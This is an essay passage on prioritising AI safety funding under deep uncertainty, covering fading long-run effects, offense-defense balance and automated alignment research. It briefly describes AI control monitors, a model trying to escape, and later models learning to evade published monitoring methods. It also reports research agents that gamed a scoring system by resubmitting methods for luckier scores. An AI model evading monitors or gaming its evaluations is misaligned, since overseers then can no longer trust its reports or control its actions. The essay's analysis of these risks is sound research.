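One argument is that the probability of a lasting effect may fall faster than its size grows. Suppose the long-run effect of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of an astronomically large effect is negligible. Thorstad supports this argument with research on how long the effects of historical shocks last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Decades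 after the American bombing of Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the others in poverty or consumption. Some effects seem to have lasted, such as the loss of trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest, but Thorstad notes that these findings are few and often controversial.

This evidence raises more doubt about broad programmes than about targeted ones, since many broad programmes aim to change economic development. It has little bearing on extinction, because no population recovers from that.

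Thorstad next argues that possible benefits and harms often cancel out. The Roman sacking of Carthage had a huge effect on Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether that effect was good or bad. Forecasting doesn't help much. Few researchers have tested forecasts over even 20 or 30 years, and their results are mixed. Thorstad knows of no tests over centuries outside narrow scientific fields.

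Finally, people can choose only among options they have thought of. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on exactly the right day, would greatly improve the course of history. A donor choosing between half a dozen blindness charities can't pick that option.

Thorstad's example of a decision that passes all three tests is the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Asteroids that large hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. He assumes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10¹³ people will live in the future. He puts the cost at no more than $7 per life saved, but his figure seems to leave out the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, much more than saving a life with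 vitamin A. With 10¹⁶ future people, which Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate, the cost falls to about $42, so the survey still passes.

AI safety research falls somewhere between the asteroid survey and the blindness charities. Extinction caused by AI would be as permanent as extinction caused by an asteroid. But while astronomers have a long record of predicting orbits, nobody has a record of predicting how a research grant changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. The worry that benefits and harms cancel out therefore applies much more strongly to a safety grant than to the asteroid survey.

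Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two views that Thorstad's argument affects very differently. Minimal longtermism says that a few kinds of decision-maker, such as philanthropists and some policymakers, should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. It may call for less than 2 per cent of the world's output. Expansive longtermism says that there are many ways to improve the far future, that the far future determines the value of nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if people spent more than half of the world's output on improving it. Greaves and Tarsney think the arguments for the minimal view are much more robust, though they don't reject the expansive one.

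If only the minimal view is right, a few targeted measures probably pass and most broad programmes don't. There would still be plenty to fund, since 2 per cent of world output is roughly $2 trillion, about 4,000 times the rough total funding for AI safety in 2026. But the minimal view doesn't exclude every broad programme. Greaves and Tarsney think that better education and foresight would probably reduce existential risk, although it is unclear by how much. If most AI safety research does as much harm as good, or if the best projects already have enough money, programmes like these could pass while most of the remaining targeted options fail.

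### When nobody knows whether a measure helps

If Thorstad is right that the long-run effects of most actions are close to zero in expectation, people can compare those actions by their short-run effects. According to the argument from unawareness, they cannot rely on this comparison, because the unknown effects do not cancel out.

Somebody with no evidence might reasonably treat good and bad surprises as equally likely. People who work on AI have plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. New technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which is a reason to be pessimistic about surprises. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which is a reason to be less pessimistic. Nobody has a principled way to weigh these two reasons against each other.

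Sceptics conclude that the expected value of a large-scale measure is a range, not a single number. Suppose a funder could defend any figure from −3 to +5 for a research programme, where doing nothing is worth 0. The programme is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the programme would make it the better option. Improving it by 0.1 only moves the range to −2.9 to +5.1, which still includes values below and above zero, so the funder still can't rank the programme against doing nothing.

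People routinely act without listing every possible consequence, as when they eat a sandwich without considering every unknown way it might kill them. Sceptics say this confidence is justified because people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten many of them safely. Neither reason applies to an intervention meant to influence superintelligence and everything after it. Superintelligence may arrive within ten years, but that would not make the effects much easier to predict, because rapid AI progress could fit a century's worth of unfamiliar events into that time.

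Skilled forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI can differ by several orders of magnitude. The best forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance, often without much analysis, but those events depend on familiar human behaviour. Past attempts to help may also have backfired. Early warnings about the dangers of AI must have seemed clearly beneficial, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it.

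A funder who writes the estimate down still relies on the same intuitions. The funder could list the main scenarios and give each one a probability and a value, but each value has to be an average over all the futures that scenario covers, including those the funder has never imagined. The scenario "humans keep control of AI", for example, includes both just democracies and permanent dictatorships.

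Consider a grant for research on AI control, which tries to let developers use AI models safely even if those models have harmful goals. A typical method is to have a weaker but more trustworthy model check the stronger one's work. The grant could have effects like these:

- A monitor catches a model that is trying to escape. But the developer, feeling safer, starts to use a more dangerous model than it would otherwise have risked.
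- The monitor prevents a small accident. But that accident might have alarmed governments into regulating AI before a larger one.
- Developers can use untrustworthy models to do safety research. But the grant draws researchers away from learning how to build trustworthy ones.
- People stay in charge of AI. But some of them use it to seize power.
- Other companies adopt the published methods. But later models learn from the same publications how to avoid them.
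- If AI systems can suffer, controlling them more tightly could make their lives worse.

Suppose the benefits lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million, and the harms raise it by somewhere between 1 and 6 in a million. The grant's net effect could then be anywhere from lowering the risk by 2 in a million to raising it by 3 in a million. More research might narrow the estimates for the harms on this list, but the size of harms that nobody has thought of would be much harder to estimate.

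Critics object that someone who accepts this argument can't say, on impartial grounds, that giving $100 to charity is better than torturing somebody, because both actions have unknown effects on the far future. Defenders accept this implication and answer that people have other moral reasons not to torture anyone. Those reasons rule out monstrous decisions, but many people will still find it easier to believe that the argument contains a mistake than to accept this implication.

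The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption that small actions can have huge permanent effects. If most lock-ins would have happened slightly later anyway, the difference that any one action makes shrinks quickly, and we may be able to judge the action by its near-term effects. If AI may soon fix values or rulers permanently, work on AI seems most important, but its unknown effects are also much harder to ignore, so the argument applies to it most strongly.

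### Keeping options open

Many people think the safe response to this much ignorance is to keep humanity's options open, by avoiding extinction and permanent dictatorship and leaving the hard decisions to later generations.

Preserving options for later generations works only if they use those options well enough to make up for any harm done in preserving them. Whether they will depends partly on whether they create digital minds that suffer and how they treat any other civilisations they meet. People today know least about these kinds of question. More options also aren't always better, because when many groups can act separately, as in the unilateralist's curse, a new option is available to the most reckless of them.

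The measure also has to preserve options in practice. An international authority with the power to stop all AI development would keep open the choice of building AI later, but it might use that power to make itself permanent.

A funder who is unsure whether preventing extinction is good can't escape that uncertainty by trying to prevent only dictatorships and other bad lock-ins. Almost anything that makes a dictatorship less likely also changes the chance of extinction, so the funder still doesn't know whether it helps overall. Saving money or knowledge for later generations has the same difficulty, because a funder who can't tell whether it is good for those generations to exist also can't tell whether it is good to make them more powerful.

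These objections defeat the claim that preserving options is safe whatever the future is like, but they don't make preserving options a bad bet. Someone who thinks people usually improve things when they have enough time and knowledge can still favour it, if they are willing to defend that belief. Certain discoveries could make the belief easier to defend, but nobody has made one. For example, if we found that civilisations that would do more harm than good usually destroy themselves before industrialising, humanity's survival so far would be a reason for optimism.

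### Replies to the argument from unawareness

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness is much like ordinary uncertainty. All models leave out details that might change the answer, but any other missing information might change it too. In their view, a decision should be judged by whether it is reasonable given what people know now. This is a good reply when the missing details resemble the ones already in the model. An engineer can build a strong bridge without imagining every storm, because storms differ mostly in degree. The reply is less convincing for the AI control grant, where each new consideration may reverse the conclusion.

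Greaves and MacAskill also suggest reserving some probability for a catch-all category of outcomes that nobody has foreseen, but it is hard to decide what that category is worth. Suppose a funder gives it a probability of 30 per cent, and the foreseen outcomes are worth 2 units on average. The measure is then worth 1.4 units if the catch-all is worth zero, but could be worth anything from −1.6 to +4.4 if the catch-all could be worth anything from −10 to +10.

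One way to narrow this range is to look at how surprises turned out in similar cases. That could work for a new medicine, because regulators have records of many earlier ones, but there are no completed cases of measures meant to shape the far future. Even if promoting peace and wisdom in 1800 has done good so far, as Tomasik's example suggests, most of its possible consequences are still to come.

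Relying on effects that are near in time may be more promising. Some philosophers propose a rule called bracketing, under which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and compare the rest. A donor could then buy bed nets without first working out how they affect the far future. But the result can depend on how the donor divides up the consequences. Grouping them by date might favour a different intervention than grouping them by the people affected, and it isn't obvious which grouping is right.

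Near-term effects could still justify a lot of work on AI. If $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, as Todd's estimate implies, and the extinction would have happened within the lifetimes of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the money saves about 800 of them in expectation. That is more than twice as many as the vitamin A saves, without counting any future generations. Tarsney's much lower figure gives about 0.00016 lives. People can check some of the intermediate steps, such as whether a monitor catches the attacks that researchers devise to test it, so the objection that nobody knows whether the money lowers the risk is weaker over twenty years than the one about the far future.

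### What a sceptic can still do

Someone who accepts only that effects fade, or that far-future effects determine few decisions, can still judge most programmes by their near-term benefits. They can make exceptions for the few that pass Tarsney's and Thorstad's tests.

Accepting the argument from unawareness changes more, but it doesn't mean that doing nothing is best, because inaction also has unknown long-run effects, as does funding more research into the question. If impartial concern for the whole future can't rank the options, people can choose for other reasons. A company can test its models because it owes its customers a safe product, a government can protect its own citizens from cyberattacks, and a donor can help people alive now. They would only have to give up the claim that these choices are best for the long run.

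People who accept this argument would also have to give up the idea that broad programmes are the modest choice when the future is hard to predict. Unawareness of possible long-run effects is at least as much of a problem for a school-building programme as for an AI monitor. Near-term benefits can still justify both, because the school teaches children and the monitor stops accidents. An indirect measure that brings no benefit until its final step, such as a speculative doctorate, loses most of its justification.

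## Whether protection can be advanced without advancing the danger

A funder who judges measures only by the next twenty years avoids the worst of the unawareness problem, but still has to tell protective work from dangerous work. If people can't recognise which technologies are protective, they may speed up the wrong ones. And if speeding up each protective technology brings forward an equal amount of danger, doing so achieves nothing.

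### Technologies that people classify differently

Nielsen discusses five technologies that thoughtful, well-informed people classify in opposite ways. Often they don't agree that the cases are difficult. Some people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive.

Two of his cases depend on how an enemy reacts. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to discourage attacks. Whether its destructive power or its deterrent effect matters more depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, nicknamed "Star Wars", would upset the balance that kept both sides from attacking,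 even though it looked purely defensive because it would only stop missiles. If the United States no longer feared retaliation, it might be readier to strike first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response.

The other three depend more on who controls the technology. A brain-computer interface could help people keep up with superintelligent AI, which is roughly what Buterin hopes for when he proposes merging people with their AI tools. It could also give a company or government influence over its users. A vaccine protects those who receive it, but a state could use it as a weapon by denying it to an enemy population. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. Geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, might limit the damage from global warming, but Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, warns that it could disrupt the Indian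 monsoon and threaten the food supply of much of the world. In 2019 Bostrom advised against developing any form of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

In 2002, Bostrom even counted superintelligence itself as protective. He expected it to help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but expected nanotechnology to do little about the dangers of superintelligence, so he thought it was better to get superintelligence first.

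This argument can fail if hurrying superintelligence makes it more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, but that having superintelligence first cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. The total risk is then about 12 per cent with superintelligence first and 19 per cent with nanotechnology first. But if hurrying superintelligence raises its own risk to 18 per cent, because people have had less time to make it safe, the total risk with superintelligence first rises to nearly 20 per cent, slightly more than with nanotechnology first.

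The argument also assumes that superintelligence would help defenders at least as much as attackers, which Nielsen thinks is not at all obvious. He wonders whether people classify technologies according to the danger they hear about most. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence. By 2024 the reverse was true, and he suspected that few people would still call work on superintelligence protective. Yet he was gradually coming to think that people might need superintelligence to develop other protections. Bostrom also counted surveillance as risk-reducing because it makes rules easier to enforce, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

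The distinction still has some use despite these disagreements. Flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft design are clearly protective, and Nielsen accepts that people can often classify technologies that already exist. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge, and those are the effects differential development is meant to address. He recommends that funders regularly get independent assessments from people with different views.

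### When people can anticipate the effects

Sandberg gives examples of people who misjudged a technology. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union, studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

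If Cold War censors couldn't spot the military use of an aircraft that radar can't see, it is natural to wonder whether anyone can judge new technologies in advance. Sandberg thinks people sometimes can, and describes conditions that make it easier:

- The danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one.
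- The technology improves in small steps. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that people can predict a time when it will be almost impossible to keep one's genome private.
- The technology spreads slowly or under somebody's control. Engineers could study how people died in cars and then add seat belts, crumple zones and airbags.

He also expects people to judge a protection more accurately when it acts directly on the danger than when it works through several intermediate effects. General-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge because they have so many uses, some good and some bad.

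These conditions explain much of the disagreement over Nielsen's cases. A vaccine acts directly on a disease, so most people can agree that it is protective. A missile shield also acts directly on its target, but its effect on the risk of war depends on what two governments do next. A brain-computer interface has too many possible uses for anyone to classify it as a whole. Geoengineering is easier to assess than one might expect from the arguments about it, because its main danger is inherent. Anything that cools the whole planet will affect countries that never agreed to it. The disagreement is over whether that danger is worth accepting.

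AI meets the conditions only partly. Sandberg notes that anyone watching software get better at handling language could have foreseen that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would enable new scams. But AI is as general-purpose as a technology can be, so asking whether AI as a whole is protective isn't useful. It is better to ask about one application, such as a tool that looks for faults in a hospital's software.

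Developers have some choice over whether a release is controlled, since they can let a few users try a model before everyone else. This gives people time to learn about it, but they may learn too late. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people could influence a technology most when it is new but are rarely aware of it then.

### How investment changes the balance between attack and defence

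Many AI applications help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attack, and that policymakers have to consider what new kinds of harm a defensive tool could make possible. Such a tool is protective if it helps defenders more than attackers, which may depend on how much both sides are already spending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their measures of the balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success, so a higher ratio means that attacking is easier. Earlier writers had sometimes treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million were just enough to defeat a $1 million defence, $6 million would be just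 enough to defeat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow it to change with the size of the defence.

Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. An attacker who finds a gap can ignore the rest of the wall. In this illustrative version, a complete wall costs 100 units, it costs 5 units to send an army through a gap, and it costs 60 to break through a finished wall:

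| Defender spends | State of the wall | Attacker needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One quarter built | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | Half built | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | Complete | 60 | 1.7 |

A defender who extends a wall from a quarter finished to half finished has spent twice as much without making the attacker spend any more, so the ratio of their spending gets worse for the defender. Finishing the wall then multiplies what the attacker must spend by twelve.

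France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but didn't extend it along the border with Belgium, apparently in large part because of the cost. Germany took advantage of this gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in a model of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software faults. When investment is low, more spending on both sides helps attackers, who can exploit the faults that defenders have missed. When investment is high enough, more spending helps defenders, because they have already found most of the faults. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow this pattern but that missile defence probably does not.

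So a technology that helps attackers and defenders equally isn't necessarily neutral, although Bostrom assumed in 2002 that it was. AI that makes everybody better at finding software faults could make the world less secure for some years and more secure afterwards. For the same reason, a funder who pays for half a defence may get much less than half the benefit.

However, more investment in defence may not always help in the end. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents an economic model in which attackers can use AI to erode the defenders' AI. Its main measure is the effect of one more unit of offensive AI divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. When this ratio is below 1, an extra unit does more for the defender than for the attacker. But unlike extending a border wall, adding defensive AI gives attackers more to erode, so the ratio rises as the defender invests, and the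 defender's early advantage can shrink.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model how the balance changes as the defender's investment grows, while *The Adversarial Discount* compares the effect of one extra unit on each side without forecasting who wins. Still, comparing the two models suggests that funders should prefer defences that don't themselves become targets. Removing a fault from a program is probably safer in this respect than installing an AI system to watch for people exploiting it.

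According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use "balance" to mean several things, including the incentive to attack, the money each side spends and the damage attacks do. The practical aim is to move the balance towards defence whichever side is ahead, so nobody has to settle who has the advantage overall.

### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

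Safety research can be worth funding even if it has some capability spillover. In the timing model used earlier, getting the defence two years sooner lowers the total risk from 11.4 to 7.8 per cent. If the same work also brings the danger forward by six months, the risk is 8.7 per cent, which is still a clear improvement. If it brings the danger forward by two and a half years, the risk rises to 12.3 per cent and the work has done harm. A funder therefore needs to know how large the spillover is compared with the benefit.

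Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more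 capable models tend to score lower on the safety benchmark.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −31% |
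| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues reasoned that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation measures little that is distinct from general capability. They concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem, including TruthfulQA, which researchers often used to study honesty.

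It was hard to tell which ones in advance, even for benchmarks that seem to measure the same property, such as calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain. Among the language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error, another common measure, had a correlation of only 20 per cent. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a model can improve its score by becoming more knowledgeable without getting better at judging its own uncertainty.

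These measurements are now mostly of historical interest, because the most capable models tested, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far behind today's. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis as training methods changed. The correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but they don't show whether safety work makes models more capable, which is what spillover means. TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability, for example, but a method could raise a model's score without improving anything else.

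To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to test the same model's capabilities before and after applying a safety method. This test would still miss some spillover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, has probably increased investment in AI as well as changing how individual models behave.

The negative correlations may be the most useful finding for a funder. Sycophancy and hazardous knowledge got worse as models became more capable, so ordinary commercial progress would not fix them. Safety research on such problems is less likely to duplicate what developers would achieve anyway.

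### Automated safety research

Some newer experiments come closer to the test of a fixed model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems do the safety research themselves. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out "well-characterized", which is an important qualification because the system works on failures that people already know how to measure.

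There were ten of these: sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is reading), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, the researchers set five Claude agents to work on a small open model. The agents read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark data, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

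The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model starts at 40 per cent on a benchmark and reaches 85 per cent, it has gained 45 of the 60 missing points, or three quarters of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 60 per cent.

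According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are an encouraging sign that protection can be advanced without advancing the danger. In 2024 sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, but here the agents reduced it by training the model on its own better answers, with no stronger model to imitate.

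For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

The comparison is less one-sided than some of the figures make it look. On deception, the automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ones 20 per cent, but Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The people had up to eight hours to design a method and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, the best score is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They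 expect people to choose what to measure and agents to search for methods that people can then refine.

In a more realistic test of the system, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

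An earlier experiment shows that success on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor, compared with 23 per cent for the best method that two of the human researchers had tuned over seven days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their own implementation was part of the reason.

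The August study rejects a safety training method if the model gets clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but it would accept a method that made the model much better at mathematics. The study is therefore incomplete evidence about spillover. It shows that safety training need not weaken a model much, but not how often it makes one stronger. The researchers could easily report gains as well as losses.

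The research system itself may do more to advance capabilities than any of its methods. Agents that can improve a deception score by trial and error could probably improve a coding score the same way, and Anthropic has made the system public. Capabilities are also often easier to measure than safety. Chen and colleagues worry that harder safety failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test. Automation could then speed up both kinds of research, but capability research more.

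Automated research may also seem to have produced a protection when it hasn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. AI systems could do these tasks badly without people or other AI systems noticing, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that their next model was safe even though it was not. The August study avoids most of this problem by using only failures that have benchmarks. Even so, a monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but agents that tried harder to cheat might be harder to catch.

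### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, developers can separate protection from danger in a different way, by controlling access to a model. A model that finds faults in software helps both the people who fix them and the criminals who exploit them, so it is hard to make purely defensive. But developers can let defenders use it before the public does, or give them a version with fewer restrictions.

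A simplified calculation shows what this could achieve. Imagine a program with 100 faults, where defenders repair every fault they find and attackers can use any that they find and the defenders miss. AI gradually raises the share that each side finds from 10 to 50 and then to 90 per cent. In the head-start columns, defenders are one stage ahead, finding 50, then 90, then 99 per cent:

| Share attackers find | No head start | Head start | Head start, but half of the known faults go unrepaired |
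|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 45 |

If defenders have no head start, the number of faults that attackers can use rises to 25 before it falls, the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. A head start almost entirely removes the dangerous middle period. But if defenders repair only half of the faults they find, the head start stops helping once attackers catch up.

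Developers and governments tried something like this in 2026. 24ur.com's *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*, a Slovenian news report that draws on Politico, describes American restrictions on the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American security agencies tested the models for cyber defence and intelligence work, while Germany and other European countries spent months trying to get access. Anthropic later extended access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. The White House limited OpenAI's newest model at the time to a small group of approved American companies. It also barred foreigners from using the most capable models, then lifted the ban after talks with allies.

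NATO joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme in November 2026, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*. The programme uses advanced models to find software faults, analyse threats and respond to incidents faster. NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A NATO official said that years could once pass between the discovery of a fault and its first use in an attack, but that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes.

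It is much harder to tell whether defenders have gained from all this. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NATO's defenders are using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that AI played a part in recent intrusions into American and Canadian ones. Access and spending are only inputs, and a tenfold rise in spending could mean that defence is getting stronger or that attacks are getting worse. Better evidence would be a fall in successful attacks on organisations that had early access, compared with similar organisations that didn't. A developer that admits organisations in several waves could test for this by choosing the order by lottery.

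Defenders also gain a head start only if their adversaries don't already have the same capabilities. Estonia's ambassador for cyber policy, Helen Popp, told Politico that NATO's allies and adversaries have access to the same capabilities, and that the question is who will use them better. If she is right, keeping a model from the public gives defenders little advantage over a hostile government, though it may still give them one over ordinary criminals.

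Repairs are likely to be the weakest step. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders benefit from greater investment only if they make it. Leading technology companies will, and some have already begun building AI into their defences. A small hospital or water company may have nobody to install the repairs, so it could end up in the last column of the table even if a well-equipped partner has found every fault in its software. Paying for technicians at such places might protect more people than giving another large company access to the model.

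Early access won't work for every danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some capabilities may favour attackers even when defenders have better models. In biology, a very good model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A software company can often fix a flaw and send the fix to its users, but someone has to find a treatment before anyone can distribute it.

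### Signs that a measure is separable

These cases suggest some questions to ask before funding a measure as protective:

1. Does it act directly on the danger? A vaccine does. A missile shield makes the world safer only if governments on both sides react well to it.
2. Could somebody use it equally well for the dangerous purpose? Encryption that resists quantum computers doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer. A system that automates safety research could probably automate capability research too.
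3. Does it improve safety when capability stays the same? Researchers can test this on a fixed model, as long as they report gains in capability as well as losses.
4. Is it useful before it is complete? Each repaired fault helps a little, but half a border wall may not. If the benefit comes only at the end, the funder needs a good reason to expect that somebody will pay for the rest.
5. Will the people in danger have it in time? A head start for defenders is worth little to a hospital that can't install the repairs.

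Few measures will do well on all five. The second question probably deserves the most weight for AI, because a tool that serves both purposes can do more harm than good even when it works as intended. Sometimes a funder can choose a more separable part of the same project. A funder worried about the spillover from automated safety research could pay for the benchmarks it lacks, especially for rare failures that get worse as models become more capable. Those benchmarks would give the agents something safe to work on, and would be of little use to a developer who only wanted a more powerful model.

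## How to estimate which measure changes most per unit of effort

A funder worried about capability spillover could pay for better safety benchmarks or train the officials who will regulate AI developers. To choose between them, the funder needs to estimate their leverage, meaning how much each would change the long-run outcome per unit of effort. Nobody can observe that effect directly, so people break leverage into parts they can estimate separately, multiply the parts together, and check which parts the answer depends on.

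### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI", also proposed the most common way to do this. It has three parts, which Cotton-Barratt later defined so that they can be multiplied:

- Importance is the good done for each percentage point of a problem that people solve.
- Tractability is the number of percentage points they solve for each 1 per cent increase in the resources going to the problem.
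- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that completely solving a problem would lower existential risk by 2 percentage points, so solving 1 per cent of it is worth 0.02 points. Suppose also that each 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem, and that people already spend $100 million a year on it, so an extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase. That $1 million would then lower existential risk by 0.02 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.002 points.

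*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit, because 80,000 Hours advises people on careers and some people are much better suited to a problem than others. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes an earlier revision of that advice, which replaced a rough tractability score with the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be 10 per cent or more for an easy problem and only 1 per cent for a slow one.

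The formula is true by definition because the units cancel, but a funder who already knew what an extra dollar would achieve wouldn't need it. The formula helps when one part is much easier to find out than the others, usually existing spending. But knowing how much others spend only helps if the size of a field is reliably related to what an extra dollar does there.

### Why an extra dollar does less in a bigger field

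Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. If W is the money going to a field and progress equals a × ln W, where a is a constant, then an extra dollar brings a/W of progress, which is inversely proportional to existing spending. If two fields have the same a, an extra dollar brings a hundred times as much progress in a field with $10 million as in one with $1 billion.

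The usual explanation is that people solve the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt expects roughly logarithmic returns in any area that contains many dissimilar problems, such as a branch of science or lobbying for a range of related policies. We can test this indirectly, because if a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly. Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed it too, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

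He also shows how to turn the pattern into a numerical estimate. If investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year, and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade, then each 3 per cent increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. Investment takes about 23 years to double at that rate, so a doubling adds about 14 months.

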